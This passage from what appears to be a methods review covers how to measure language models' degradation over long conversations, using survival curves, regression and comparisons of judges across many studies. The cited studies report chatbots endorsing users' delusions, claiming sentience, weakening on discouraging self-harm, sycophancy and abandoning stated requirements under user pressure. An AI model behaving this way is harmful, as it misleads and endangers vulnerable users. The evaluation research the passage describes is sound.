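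The longer instructions lowered the models' scores by 3 to 5 points, and spreading them over three turns lowered scores by another 11 to 13. Rawal and colleagues attribute the second drop to the difficulty of revising earlier work as the requirements change. Their scoring may also have contributed, because in the expansion tasks they joined the code from all three replies before testing it. An error in an early reply could therefore make the combined code fail even if the final reply was correct.

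They conclude that longer context alone doesn't explain the decline. This is convincing for histories of a few hundred tokens, but it can't be extended to histories of 100,000, where even irrelevant text may cause models trouble. The experiment also provides little evidence about larger numbers of turns. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the researchers spread the work over as many as ten turns.

| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns | 10 turns |
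|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 54% | 48% | 42% | 38% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 50% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 36% | 36% | 34% | 32% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, two thirds of the decline had happened by the third turn. Between the third and tenth turns, each lost 4 points, or two tasks out of 50, while o4-mini lost 10 points. The sample is too small to say whether the models differ, but the early drop resembles the one Laban and Hayashi found between one piece and two.

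### The same message after a longer history

In a factorial design, the evaluator scores the model on the same request in every condition. This is hard with a simulated user who reacts to the model. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), the same simulated person, a former teacher with religious delusions, talks to a model under two sets of conditions. By turn 13, the conversations differed, although in both she was planning to remove her mother from a medical facility against medical advice. A difference between the model's replies at that point could come from the conditions, the different paths the conversations had taken, or the wording of her latest message.

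Replay avoids this problem. The evaluator gives a model a fixed, recorded history and scores only its next reply, which never becomes part of the history. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did something similar with their role-playing conversations.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replays real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. In the main test, the model replies to each user message in an excerpt of up to 20 messages, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows a particular behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

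To measure the effect of history, Moore and colleagues put earlier messages from the same conversation in front of the excerpt. With 350 additional messages, or roughly 175 turns, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 percent of replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. The excerpt itself, including the user's latest message, didn't change, so harder questions late in the conversation can't explain a difference between replies to the same excerpt.

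But the two percentages may not cover the same excerpts. Excerpts from near the start of a conversation don't have 350 messages before them, so the researchers left them out at that depth. The 30.0 percent matches GPT-5.4's result on all the self-harm excerpts, which suggests that the baseline includes them. If the excluded excerpts were easier than the others, the rate would have risen even without an effect of history. An evaluator can avoid this by using the same excerpts at every depth, as Moore and colleagues did in companion analyses of delusional behavior and of discouraging violence. The self-harm test also uses only 40 excerpts from six people.

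### Separating length from the chatbot's earlier behavior

A longer history from one of these conversations also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. Sinha and colleagues handled this in their dictionary task by writing the earlier replies themselves and controlling how many were wrong. Moore and colleagues wanted to keep the real conversations intact, so they adjusted for the earlier replies statistically. They fitted

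y = α + β₁ × (N / 100) + β₂ × (p / 0.1) + ε

Here y is 1 if the new reply shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of added messages, and p is the share of the chatbot's earlier replies in the context that show the same behavior. ε is the part of y that N and p don't explain. β₁ is the change in the probability of the behavior when N rises by 100 messages and p stays the same. β₂ is the change when p rises by 10 percentage points and N stays the same.

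| Behavior | Estimated effect of 100 more messages, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expressing love or friendship, or claiming a unique connection | about +6 |
| Delusional behavior, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient | about +4 |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about −4 |
| Sycophancy | no clear effect |
| Helping with self-harm or violence | no clear effect |

GPT-5.4 behaved worse with more history in three of the five categories, even after the adjustment. The test found no effect on helping with harm, but this is only weak reassurance about length because GPT-5.4 almost never helped with harm in the main test. Sycophancy was common enough to rise or fall. These differences mean that a single figure can't describe how the same 100 messages affect every behavior.

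The adjustment for earlier behavior is also incomplete. Because p is a share, it doesn't record how many examples the context contains. If a tenth of the chatbot's replies endorse a delusion, there is one example among 10 replies but 18 among 180. If the number of examples matters, the regression would wrongly attribute its effect to the length of the history. The judge's mistakes also make p a noisy measure of the chatbot's behavior (the scoring method agreed with human labels only 77.9 percent of the time), so part of that behavior's effect can end up in β₁.

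The equation has no term for user pressure. The added messages come from the same distressed people, who may have spent those 100 messages declaring love for the chatbot, defending a delusion or demanding agreement. A longer history therefore tends to bring more pressure, and β₁ combines the effect of pressure with those of turns and tokens. Adding a measure of pressure to the regression would help, but pressure might rise so closely with turns and tokens that the regression couldn't separate their effects. A better test would replace the added messages with neutral conversation of the same length and compare the replies to the same excerpt.

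The equation also assumes that 100 messages have the same effect at every point in a conversation. It would therefore give a misleadingly steady rate of decline for a model that changes sharply in the first 50 messages and then stays the same.

As with any prewritten history, GPT-5.4 had to continue from another model's replies, mostly GPT-4o's. Replay also doesn't fully reproduce the original product. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the excerpts, it showed delusional behavior in 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent in the original transcripts. They had selected the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so new replies should look better on average. The original chatbot may also have had a different system prompt or memories of other conversations, which the replay left out.

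### The same history with opposite effects

Giving several models the same history can show whether one clock works for all of them. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) recorded a conversation in which a researcher played a user who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, GPT-5 Instant, went along with him. The researchers then gave five other models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116 (about 30,000 tokens), followed by the same test messages. Human raters scored the replies. Nicholls and colleagues sometimes use "turn" for a single message, so 116 turns may mean 58 exchanges.

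GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe with more history, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. When the latter two tried to redirect the conversation, they often referred to the existing relationship with the user and took responsibility for earlier replies.

All five models received identical text, so the conversation was equally long for each in turns, words, semantic distance and user pressure. No clock computed from the conversation alone can put both groups on the same curve. An evaluator has to estimate a separate curve for each model, and some of those curves may slope upward.

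*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the study for testing only five models and using a less controlled, adaptive script. The adaptive script matters less for comparing the models, because the researcher adapted to GPT-5 Instant's replies while recording the conversation, then gave the other models the same finished transcript. But with only one transcript, the results may depend on this particular user and delusion.

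The study is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because the conversation also becomes more extreme as it gets longer. After 50 turns, the user and the chatbot are still speculating about philosophy and odd perceptions. By the end, the chatbot has taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and the user believes he can edit reality. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant may have responded to these clearer warning signs, and might have noticed them just as well in a ten-turn conversation. To find out, an evaluator could compress the same escalation into ten turns, or put a hundred turns of ordinary conversation before it.

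## Fitting dose-response curves and checking that they reproduce

Models that get worse over a conversation can do so along very different curves. A model that loses a little accuracy at every turn should do much worse at turn 50 than at turn 10. One that loses 15 points at the second turn and nothing afterwards should do about equally well at both, so capping conversations at 10 turns wouldn't help.

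### Early drops and floors

*ThReadMed-QA*, published in March 2026, tests five models over the course of real patients' consultations. The table shows their average scores out of 100. The 95 percent intervals extend about 2.5 to 5 points on either side of each score.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turns 4 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
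| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

The paper describes three curve shapes. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts high and drops sharply, losing 25 points by turn 3. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash drop at turn 2 and then level off at low scores. The paper describes Llama 3.3 70B as declining at every turn, but its average score for turns 4 to 6 is slightly higher than its score at turn 3. All five curves look more like an early drop followed by a low plateau, and they differ mainly in the size of the drop.

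The later scores also come from fewer conversations. All 238 consultations have three turns, but only 109 have a fourth, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth (turn 5 in the paper's numbering, which starts at zero). Patients who ask five follow-up questions may have different problems from those who ask two. An evaluator could check for this by plotting the 40 consultations with a sixth turn separately, across all six turns.

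To find out why scores fell, the researchers replaced each model's earlier replies with the physicians' real ones. This lowered GPT-5's score at turn 3 from 59.0 to 50.0 and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 47.3 to 50.8. They conclude that most of the decline comes from harder follow-up questions. The experiment is good evidence that the models' own bad replies were not the main cause. But the follow-up questions still came at turn 3, so their difficulty can't be separated from the number of turns. Rewriting each follow-up as a complete question and asking it at turn 1 would separate the two. If difficulty explains the drop, the curve's shape depends on these patients' questions and could differ for other consultations.

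A flat curve may also mean that the evaluator started measuring too late. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, make yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. Each judgment followed 5, 10, 20 or 50 turns in which most of the answers were "yes" or most were "no". This history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 turns had the same effect as 50. The effect must have reached its full size by the fifth turn, so the experiment can't show whether one earlier turn is enough or it takes four.

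Extrapolating to longer texts is no safer. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models' scores fell by a roughly constant number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some kept declining gradually while others dropped sharply. An evaluator who stopped at 128,000 tokens could not have predicted the sharp drops from the earlier results.

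### Does drift settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models drift away from their instructions only up to a point and then hover around an equilibrium. They measured drift as the difference between the tested model's probabilities for the next token, q, and those of GPT-4.1, p, given the same conversation:

D = Σ q × log(q / p)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. The researchers model its change from one turn to the next as

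D₍t+1₎ = D₍t₎ + g(D₍t₎) + η₍t₎ − δ₍t₎

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or return, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original instructions. If g lowers D when D is high and raises it when D is low, D settles around the level where g is zero.

To estimate that level, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

average change in D = a + b × D

The change is zero at the equilibrium, D = −a/b. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user made increasingly informal requests. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the equilibrium was 14.8. On this line, a D of 20 should fall by about 5.5 at the next turn, and a D of 10 should rise by about 5.

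In a second task, three open-weight models played customers of a shop or an airline, and D again stayed within a fairly narrow range. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average D by 6 to 12 percent and raised an automated judge's ratings from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence for an equilibrium. Random noise around a constant level produces a slope b near −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by an ordinary one. Such a slope can also appear when D is rising without limit. If D rises by 0.5 at every turn, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 4, close to what the researchers found for Llama-3.1-70B, the expected slope over eight turns is about −0.94. The fitted line would give an equilibrium even though none exists.

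Two of the fitted lines also conflict with the paper's account. Reminders raised the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B in the rewriting task from 14.8 to 15.7, although the paper reports a consistent downward shift. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope b was −2.44. A slope below −2 means each correction overshoots by more than the original deviation, so D would swing more and more widely instead of settling. An eight-turn conversation provides only seven changes to fit, so these slopes are probably just imprecise.

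Some measures level off while others keep rising in the same conversations. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models research briefs with firm requirements, such as a budget, and then had a user repeatedly ask for more novel or more rigorous proposals. The share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that stretched or broke a requirement rose from 42 percent at turn 1 to 79 percent at turn 2, but only to 87 percent by turn 5. For GPT-5.4 it never exceeded 21 percent. The complexity of the proposals, averaged over both models, kept increasing, by 1.13 points on a four-point scale at turn 2 and by another 0.51 by turn 5. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which studied models talking to each other, the distance from the opening topic also kept growing.

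### Hazards with one peak or two

The relevant curve for first failures is the hazard. In the September 2026 study by Bogdanov and colleagues, agents chose at each of 20 steps between a small immediate reward and a larger one at the end. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small each had an early peak and a late one.

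Across all eight models, 6.2 percent of runs failed at the first step and 17.6 percent had failed by the last, so the hazard after the first step averaged about 0.7 percent per step. Assuming a constant hazard would give an estimate of just under 1 percent per step, which is far too low for the first step and somewhat too high for the rest.

These shapes may not carry over to ordinary conversations. The software told the agents the current step and the total number of steps, so a late peak might be a reaction to the countdown. Each model's curve also combines 64 experimental conditions. An agent with a child's persona had odds of failing at any given step 8.65 times as high as one with an adult's. If the agents with the most impulsive personas drop out first, the combined hazard falls even if no individual agent becomes more patient.

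### From transcripts to a half-failure dose

An evaluator who wants to compare clocks should record the turn number, the token count by source, the number of tokens still in the context, the user message's embedding and any objection at every turn. Saving the full transcripts lets the evaluator compute other clocks later.

Next, the evaluator should define failure before looking at the results. On a scale from 0 to 4, failure could mean any score below 4 or only a score of 0, and the two definitions can produce different curves. In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the time to the first unsafe reply for models that read both images and text, then repeated the analysis with other thresholds for "unsafe".

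Then the evaluator chooses a family of curves. If x is the reading on the clock, three useful families are

constant hazard: S(x) = e^(−λx)

S-curve in log dose: S(x) = 1 / (1 + (x / x₅₀)^k)

decline to a floor: score(x) = f + (s − f) × e^(−x/τ)

In the first curve, λ is the hazard per unit of the clock, and half the conversations have failed at x = 0.693/λ. In the second curve, x₅₀ is the dose at which half have failed, and k sets how steep the curve is. With x₅₀ = 24 turns and k = 3, 89 percent of conversations survive 12 turns and 11 percent survive 48. The third curve is for scores that can recover, such as accuracy. It starts at s and approaches the floor f, and a larger τ makes the decline slower.

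A flexible curve can fit a few points perfectly and still predict badly, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the curve is right. With a floor of 54.0, the floor curve passes exactly through GPT-5's first three scores in *ThReadMed-QA*, but it predicts an average of 55.7 for turns 4 to 6, weighted by the number of consultations at each turn. The actual average was 61.4, with an interval from 56.9 to 66.0. This error doesn't prove that this family of curves is wrong, because the first three scores are also uncertain and only the longer consultations continue past turn 3.

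It's also possible to avoid choosing a shape. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated a separate baseline for every step:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α₍t₎ + β × conditions

where h is the hazard, α₍t₎ is the baseline at step t, and β measures the effect of conditions such as the persona. This can reproduce a hazard with two peaks, which neither survival curve above can. The cost is that it needs many failures and can't predict beyond the last step observed.

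The fit has to include censored conversations, meaning those that had not failed when the test ended. Suppose six of ten conversations fail, at turns 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the other four have not failed when the test ends at turn 20. If the hazard is constant, its estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of turns at risk, or 6 / 134 = 4.5 percent per turn, which gives a half-failure dose of about 15 turns. Discarding the four censored conversations would give 6 / 54 = 11 percent and a half-failure dose of about 6 turns. Counting them as failures at turn 20 would give a half-failure dose of about 9 turns.

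The Kaplan-Meier method builds the survival curve from the hazard observed at each turn, without assuming that the curve belongs to a particular family. In this example it puts the half-failure point at turn 12. With ten conversations, the gap between 12 and 15 could be chance, but with a thousand it would suggest that the hazard isn't constant. Both methods assume that conversations don't end because the model is about to fail. This is reasonable when the evaluator stops every test at turn 20, but not when users leave because the answers have started to get worse.

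If fewer than half the conversations fail, there may be no half-failure dose to estimate. Any half-failure dose for Bogdanov and colleagues' combined data would be an extrapolation, so the dose at which 10 percent of conversations have failed is a better summary of those data.

To compare clocks, the evaluator needs predictions of the same thing from each. A failure rate per token and a failure rate per objection have different units, but both imply a probability that the model fails at a particular turn:

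p = 1 − S(x after the turn) / S(x before the turn)

The better clock assigns higher failure probabilities to the turns where failures happened and lower ones to the turns where they didn't. A clock that counts only objections doesn't advance during a neutral turn, so it gives a failure there a probability of zero, and one such failure would rule it out. Adding a small constant risk to every turn avoids rejecting a useful clock because of one stray mistake.

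### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs three conditions, with every objection and every amount of text set in advance. In the first, each turn adds 200 tokens and the user objects every fourth turn. The second differs only in that the user objects every second turn. The third keeps that rate of objection but adds 800 tokens per turn. The half-failure doses for these conditions are invented.

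| Condition | Turns | Tokens | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 4,800 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 2,400 | 6 |
| Third | 12 | 9,600 | 6 |

The dose at which half the conversations fail varies twofold across the three conditions when measured in turns, fourfold in tokens and not at all in objections, so objections are the best of these measures here. If another measure had been right, the three conditions would have produced a different pattern. The next table shows the turn at which half the conversations would then have failed, with the first condition fixed at turn 24. For semantic path length, it assumes an average step of 0.3 in the first two conditions and 0.1 in the third.

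| Clock that determines failure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Turns | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Tokens | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Semantic path length | 24 | 24 | 70 |

The turns in the first two conditions are equally long and shift the meaning by equal amounts, so comparing these conditions can only separate the effect of user objections from the effects of turns, tokens and semantic distance. The third condition is needed to separate those three effects from one another.

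For a clock to be ideal, the whole survival curve must match across conditions, not just the halfway point. If 10 percent of conversations have failed by the first objection in one condition and by the fifth in another, something besides the number of objections matters. The coefficient of variation can also miss such differences because it reduces all the failures to one number.

The evaluator should then predict a fourth condition before running it. Suppose the user objects every sixth turn, each turn adds 100 tokens, and the average step in meaning is 0.05. Six objections take 36 turns. For the other clocks, the average half-failure dose from the first three conditions gives turn 16 for turns, turn 56 for tokens and turn 76 for semantic path length. A result near turn 36 would strongly support the objection clock, because the other predictions are far from it, whereas a result near turn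 26 would count against all four clocks.

This fourth condition can distinguish the clocks because they predict failure at widely separated turns. If it instead had an objection every third turn and 400 tokens per turn, the objection, turn and token clocks would predict failure around turns 18, 16 and 14, and distinguishing them would take a very large experiment.

### Getting the same curve twice

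A half-failure dose needs an uncertainty interval. For the S-curve, if all n conversations run until they fail, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed half-failure dose is about

2 / (k × √n)

With k = 3 and 100 conversations, a half-failure dose of 24 turns has a 95 percent interval of about 21 to 27. With 25 conversations, the interval is 18 to 31. Small experiments can therefore seem to reproduce each other because their intervals are wide enough to overlap even when the true doses differ. A better approach is to set a tolerance beforehand, such as half-failure doses within 20 percent of each other, and to collect enough data that the interval for the ratio of the doses falls within that tolerance.

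Repeating a conversation with a new random seed shows how much chance matters, but it adds less information than using a new question. Temkit had 8,387 measurements from only 63 test items, about 133 per item. Measurements of the same item resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.066. The effective number of independent measurements is

8,387 / (1 + 132 × 0.066) ≈ 870

Even this weak correlation reduces the effective sample size to about a tenth of its apparent size. An evaluator who resamples the data to compute a confidence interval should therefore draw whole questions, with all their conversations, rather than individual replies.

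The curve should also reproduce with a different simulated user. Tang and colleagues saw fewer collapses when a smaller model played the user, so two laboratories using different simulated users could find different half-failure doses, measured in objections, even if they counted objections the same way.

Changing the judge may move the whole curve up or down without altering its slope. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the same proposals from seven models. GPT-5.4's scores were 0.535 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4, but for each model, the two judges' estimates of the effect of pressure differed by at most 0.18 points. They disagreed much more once Kruthof used a cutoff to turn the scores into pass or fail. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in 76 percent of runs according to Claude Opus 4.6 and in 96 percent according to GPT-5.4. A half-failure dose depends on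 such a cutoff, so it can change with the judge even when the estimated decline does not.

The estimated effect also depends on the software that extracts the answers. Temkit's first program for extracting "yes" and "no" missed some "yes" answers, and correcting it increased the estimate by about a fifth. Even the corrected program could not classify 7 percent of the answers. Depending on what those answers would have been, the standardized effect could be from 0.03 to 0.32, compared with the reported 0.17.

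Finally, the result should hold when the evaluator changes the length of the messages, as in the third and fourth conditions of the worked example. This check is the hardest to pass by accident because it changes how the clocks relate to each other, rather than repeating the conversations in which they increased together.

### The closest published tests

No published study appears to have fitted curves for turns, tokens, semantic distance and user pressure to the same conversations and then tested those curves under new conditions. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of their conversations for testing, but these came from the same eight-turn setup as the rest. Three curve families ranked the test conversations by survival time almost equally well, so the test gave little basis for choosing a curve shape.

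The nearest equivalent, Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), tested single long answers. It gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing some of the words in word lists with no overall meaning. The 2,958 requests each contained up to 10,240 words and 256 rules. Kutomanov compared many possible measures of load, including text length, the number of rules and a word's position in the answer, partly by how well they predicted accuracy in conditions left out of the fit.

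No single measure was enough to predict the language model's accuracy. With eight rules, it made about half the replacements correctly when the text had eight distinct words and nearly all of them when it had 64, even though the second text was longer. In this comparison, the share of words that needed replacing mattered more than the length of the text or the number of rules. The final statistical model combines five measures, and it needs an interaction between length and position because doubling the text reduced accuracy much more near the start of the answer than near the end. Adding more interactions improved the fit but not the predictions for new conditions.

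Kutomanov estimates that GPT-4o mini can apply 37 or 38 rules with 95 percent accuracy, but only 18 or 19 if every word needs replacing. A limit stated only as a number of rules would therefore be wrong by a factor of two for some texts. Kutomanov also used the predictions for left-out conditions to choose the measures, so they are a weaker test than predictions for conditions left untouched until the end.

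Kruthof's experiment comes closer to an ordinary conversation, although it doesn't fit competing curves. Over the same number of turns, some users pressed for improvements and others only wrote "Continue." Pressure lowered adherence to the requirements by 0.34 points after adjusting for total tokens. Among the conversations with pressure, output length did not predict adherence. This favors pressure over turns and tokens, at least for six-turn conversations about research proposals. Kruthof has released the transcripts, so other researchers could compute all four measures of length at every turn and fit a curve for each to the same data. To test the result, they would still need new conversations with different message lengths and request spacing.

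## How the choice of clock changes an evaluation's conclusions

Most evaluators plot their results on a single clock, usually turns. That choice alone can decide which of two models appears to last longer.

### Rankings that reverse

Suppose users send 50-token messages to two models. Model A writes 150-token replies, and half its conversations have failed by turn 20. Model B writes 600-token replies, and half its conversations have failed by turn 12.

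| Model | Tokens per turn | Half-failure dose in turns | Half-failure dose in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| B | 650 | 12 | 7,800 |

A lasts longer than B when length is counted in turns, but not when it is counted in tokens. Both rankings are correct, and the more useful one depends on how the model will be used. A is the better choice for someone who needs fifteen short answers, while B might suit someone who wants a lot of text, because it writes 7,200 tokens of replies before half its conversations fail, compared with 3,000 for A.

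If n is the half-failure dose in turns and k is the number of tokens per turn, the ranking reverses when

k_B / k_A > n_A / n_B

Here the left side is 3.25 and the right side is 1.67. Longer user messages bring the left side closer to 1, because they add the same number of tokens to both models' turns. If users wrote more than 525 tokens per message and the models still failed at the same turns, A would be ahead on both clocks. An evaluator can check for a reversal using only the average message lengths. To find out whether B's long replies contribute to its failures, the evaluator has to give both models prewritten histories with replies of equal length.

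Reply length can also affect the score itself. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, using criteria written for each conversation. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 across the models. A statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. *Audio MultiChallenge* also found a strong, roughly linear relationship between a model's average reply length and its score. Long replies can therefore make a model look better on a chart plotted by tokens, both by raising its score and by stretching its curve to the right.

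Models can also change rank along a single clock if their curves cross. When a user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, Islam and colleagues found sycophantic reasoning in 37 percent of Grok 4.2 Reasoning's replies, about twice the rate of the best model. When the user made the suggestion after the model had answered correctly, Grok's rate was 11 percent, the lowest of the five models.

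Conversation length doesn't always affect results much. *TutorCaseBench* (October 2026) tests how 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, respond to students who refuse a task, withdraw or become distressed. It compares dialogues of 4, 6 and 8 messages, which it calls turns. Average scores were 45.8, 46.6 and 46.8 percent, and the models' rankings changed little (rank correlations of 0.916 and 0.911).

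These results are reassuring for short tests with a fixed history. Every model received the same dialogue and wrote only the next reply, so a wordy model could not lengthen its own context or build on its own mistakes. The dialogues also ran for only two to four exchanges, so the results do not show whether the rankings would change after forty.

### Conversations that drop out

An average at turn 15 covers only the conversations that reached turn 15. In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, simulated users could leave before the 15-turn limit, and they left mainly because the model had failed to help. One model's scores (Doubao-Pro) declined slightly over the turns. The true decline may have been larger, because the later averages left out many of the worst conversations.

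Conversations that end early can make a decline look like an improvement. Suppose 60 conversations start with a score of 80 and fall to 74 by turn 10, while another 40 start at 60 and end before turn 10. The average score rises from 72 at turn 1 to 74 at turn 10, although every conversation that reached turn 10 lost 6 points.

The warning sign is that fewer conversations remain at later turns. *EmoHarbor* shows the number remaining behind its per-turn averages and plots a survival curve for each model. An evaluator can also plot the 60 lasting conversations separately to show the fall from 80 to 74. The survival curve is still needed because that line covers only the conversations that went well enough to continue.

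Another way to keep every conversation in the average is to plot behavior against the share of the session that has elapsed. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) did this with 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant. In sessions that checked on memory and thinking, the share of replies that drifted from the intended session peaked at 30 percent, 70 to 80 percent of the way through. But the 75 percent mark falls between turns 7 and 8 in a ten-turn session and at turn 30 in a forty-turn session. Nobody knows the share elapsed until the session is over, so a company couldn't use this clock to step in during a conversation.

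When a test stops at the first failure, the length of a conversation depends partly on its outcome. This is why path length predicted the outcome almost perfectly in Ozmen and Majumdar's adversarial conversations. The way a dataset is built can create the same problem. In one collection used by *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), all 750 risky sessions had three turns and all 1,050 safe ones had one, so counting turns alone would separate them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

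When every session had three turns, one of the paper's own detectors scored 0.08, meaning it ranked most pairs in the wrong order, while another scored 0.99. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the safe three-turn sessions came from a different collection and the second detector may have responded to the difference in source.

Evaluators can check for this problem by measuring how well the number of turns alone predicts the result. They can prevent it by running every conversation to a planned length and recording the first failure without stopping there.

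### Judges that read longer transcripts

When a language model judges whole transcripts, it has more text to read at every turn, and its own mistakes can look like changes in the model under test. If p is the true share of unsafe replies, d is the share of them that the judge detects, and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then

measured unsafe share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 10 percent of a model's replies are unsafe at every turn, so the model doesn't degrade at all.

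| Judge's performance | d | f | Measured unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At turn 5 | 90% | 2% | 10.8% |
| At turn 50, if it misses more | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| At turn 50, if it raises more false alarms | 90% | 12% | 19.8% |

The model appears to get safer in one case and almost twice as dangerous in the other. Judges do tend to miss more in long texts. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models and eight clinicians classified 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, inserted after up to 200 messages of a transcript. The models' F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell in every model family as the number of preceding messages grew. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 messages.

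Even at 200 messages, eight of the nine proprietary models outscored the clinicians. Performance also depended on the content of the earlier conversation, and adversarial text reduced it most. In therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89 percent of the loss in the top models. Evaluators can do this with little effort by repeating the scoring instructions after the transcript. Dilution may partly explain the loss, as it did for the safety classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested.

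An evaluator who knows d and f at each length can correct the measured share:

p = (measured unsafe share − f) / (d − f)

After the correction, both bad judges in the table give the true 10 percent. The correction fails when d equals f, that is, when the judge flags safe and unsafe replies equally often. *trajectory-judge* (2026) found a case of this by planting faults in an agent's work and pairing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. On four of the six kinds of fault, the agent's final reply was identical in both runs. A judge that read only the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of the faulty runs and flagged the matching clean runs just as often.

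Planted faults can also show whether a judge finds the right turn. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generated pairs of conversations in which only one contains a flaw, in one known turn. A judge gets credit only if it names the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Among 21 judges, GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had also generated the conversations, but seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had. Evaluators should therefore avoid using the same model to write and judge the conversations. Repeating such a test with the flaw at turn 5 and then at turn 50 would give a value of d for each length, and the clean copies would give f.

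The wording of the judge's task can also change when failures appear to occur. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, 94 percent of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply, and about 60 percent came in the last two replies. But the judge quoted the clearest failure, which wasn't always the first, so a survival curve fitted to those quotes would overstate how long the models lasted. To time the first failure, an evaluator has to score every reply.

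### Scoring a reply alone and in context

If evaluators show the judge only the latest message and reply, the judge has about as much to read at turn 50 as at turn 5, provided messages stay similar in length. But the judge then can't check whether the reply contradicts an earlier one, breaks an instruction from turn 2 or gives in to the user's eighth objection. Scoring each reply both with and without the earlier conversation gives more information than either score alone.

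| Score when the judge sees only the latest exchange | Score when the judge sees everything | What the evaluator should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The replies are getting worse on their own terms |
| Steady | Falls | The model forgets or contradicts earlier text, or the judge makes more mistakes on long transcripts |
| Falls | Steady | Later replies rely on earlier messages that the judge needs to see |

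The middle row needs a further test. An evaluator could show the judge the latest exchange plus only the earlier messages that matter for the score, such as the original instruction. If the score still falls, a long transcript isn't the explanation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* shortened the transcript differently, showing the judge the user's messages but not the model's earlier replies. More history doesn't necessarily help a judge. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a three-step view of an agent's work raised the false alarm rate from 38 to 47 percent, though the difference was only three runs.

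Human ratings can be too inconsistent to measure degradation from turn to turn. Rein and colleagues withdrew such a measure from *DistressBench* because clinicians barely agreed on the individual turns. Agreement was about 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 when clinicians rated the final reply in the same conversations. Models scored 68.5 percent on conversations with several turns and 74.2 percent on those with one, but Rein and colleagues do not attribute this gap to degradation, since the longer conversations may have been harder.

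The evaluation scored only the final reply. When models instead got credit for anything they had done right at any turn, they met another 13.5 percent of the criteria. Under that rule, additional turns can never lower a score, because a model that names a crisis line at turn 1 keeps the credit even if it gives useless advice at turn 3. Counting a failure at any turn has the opposite effect, since additional turns can only make a long conversation look worse. Scoring each reply separately avoids both effects, if raters can agree on the scores.

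### Test users who write more than real ones

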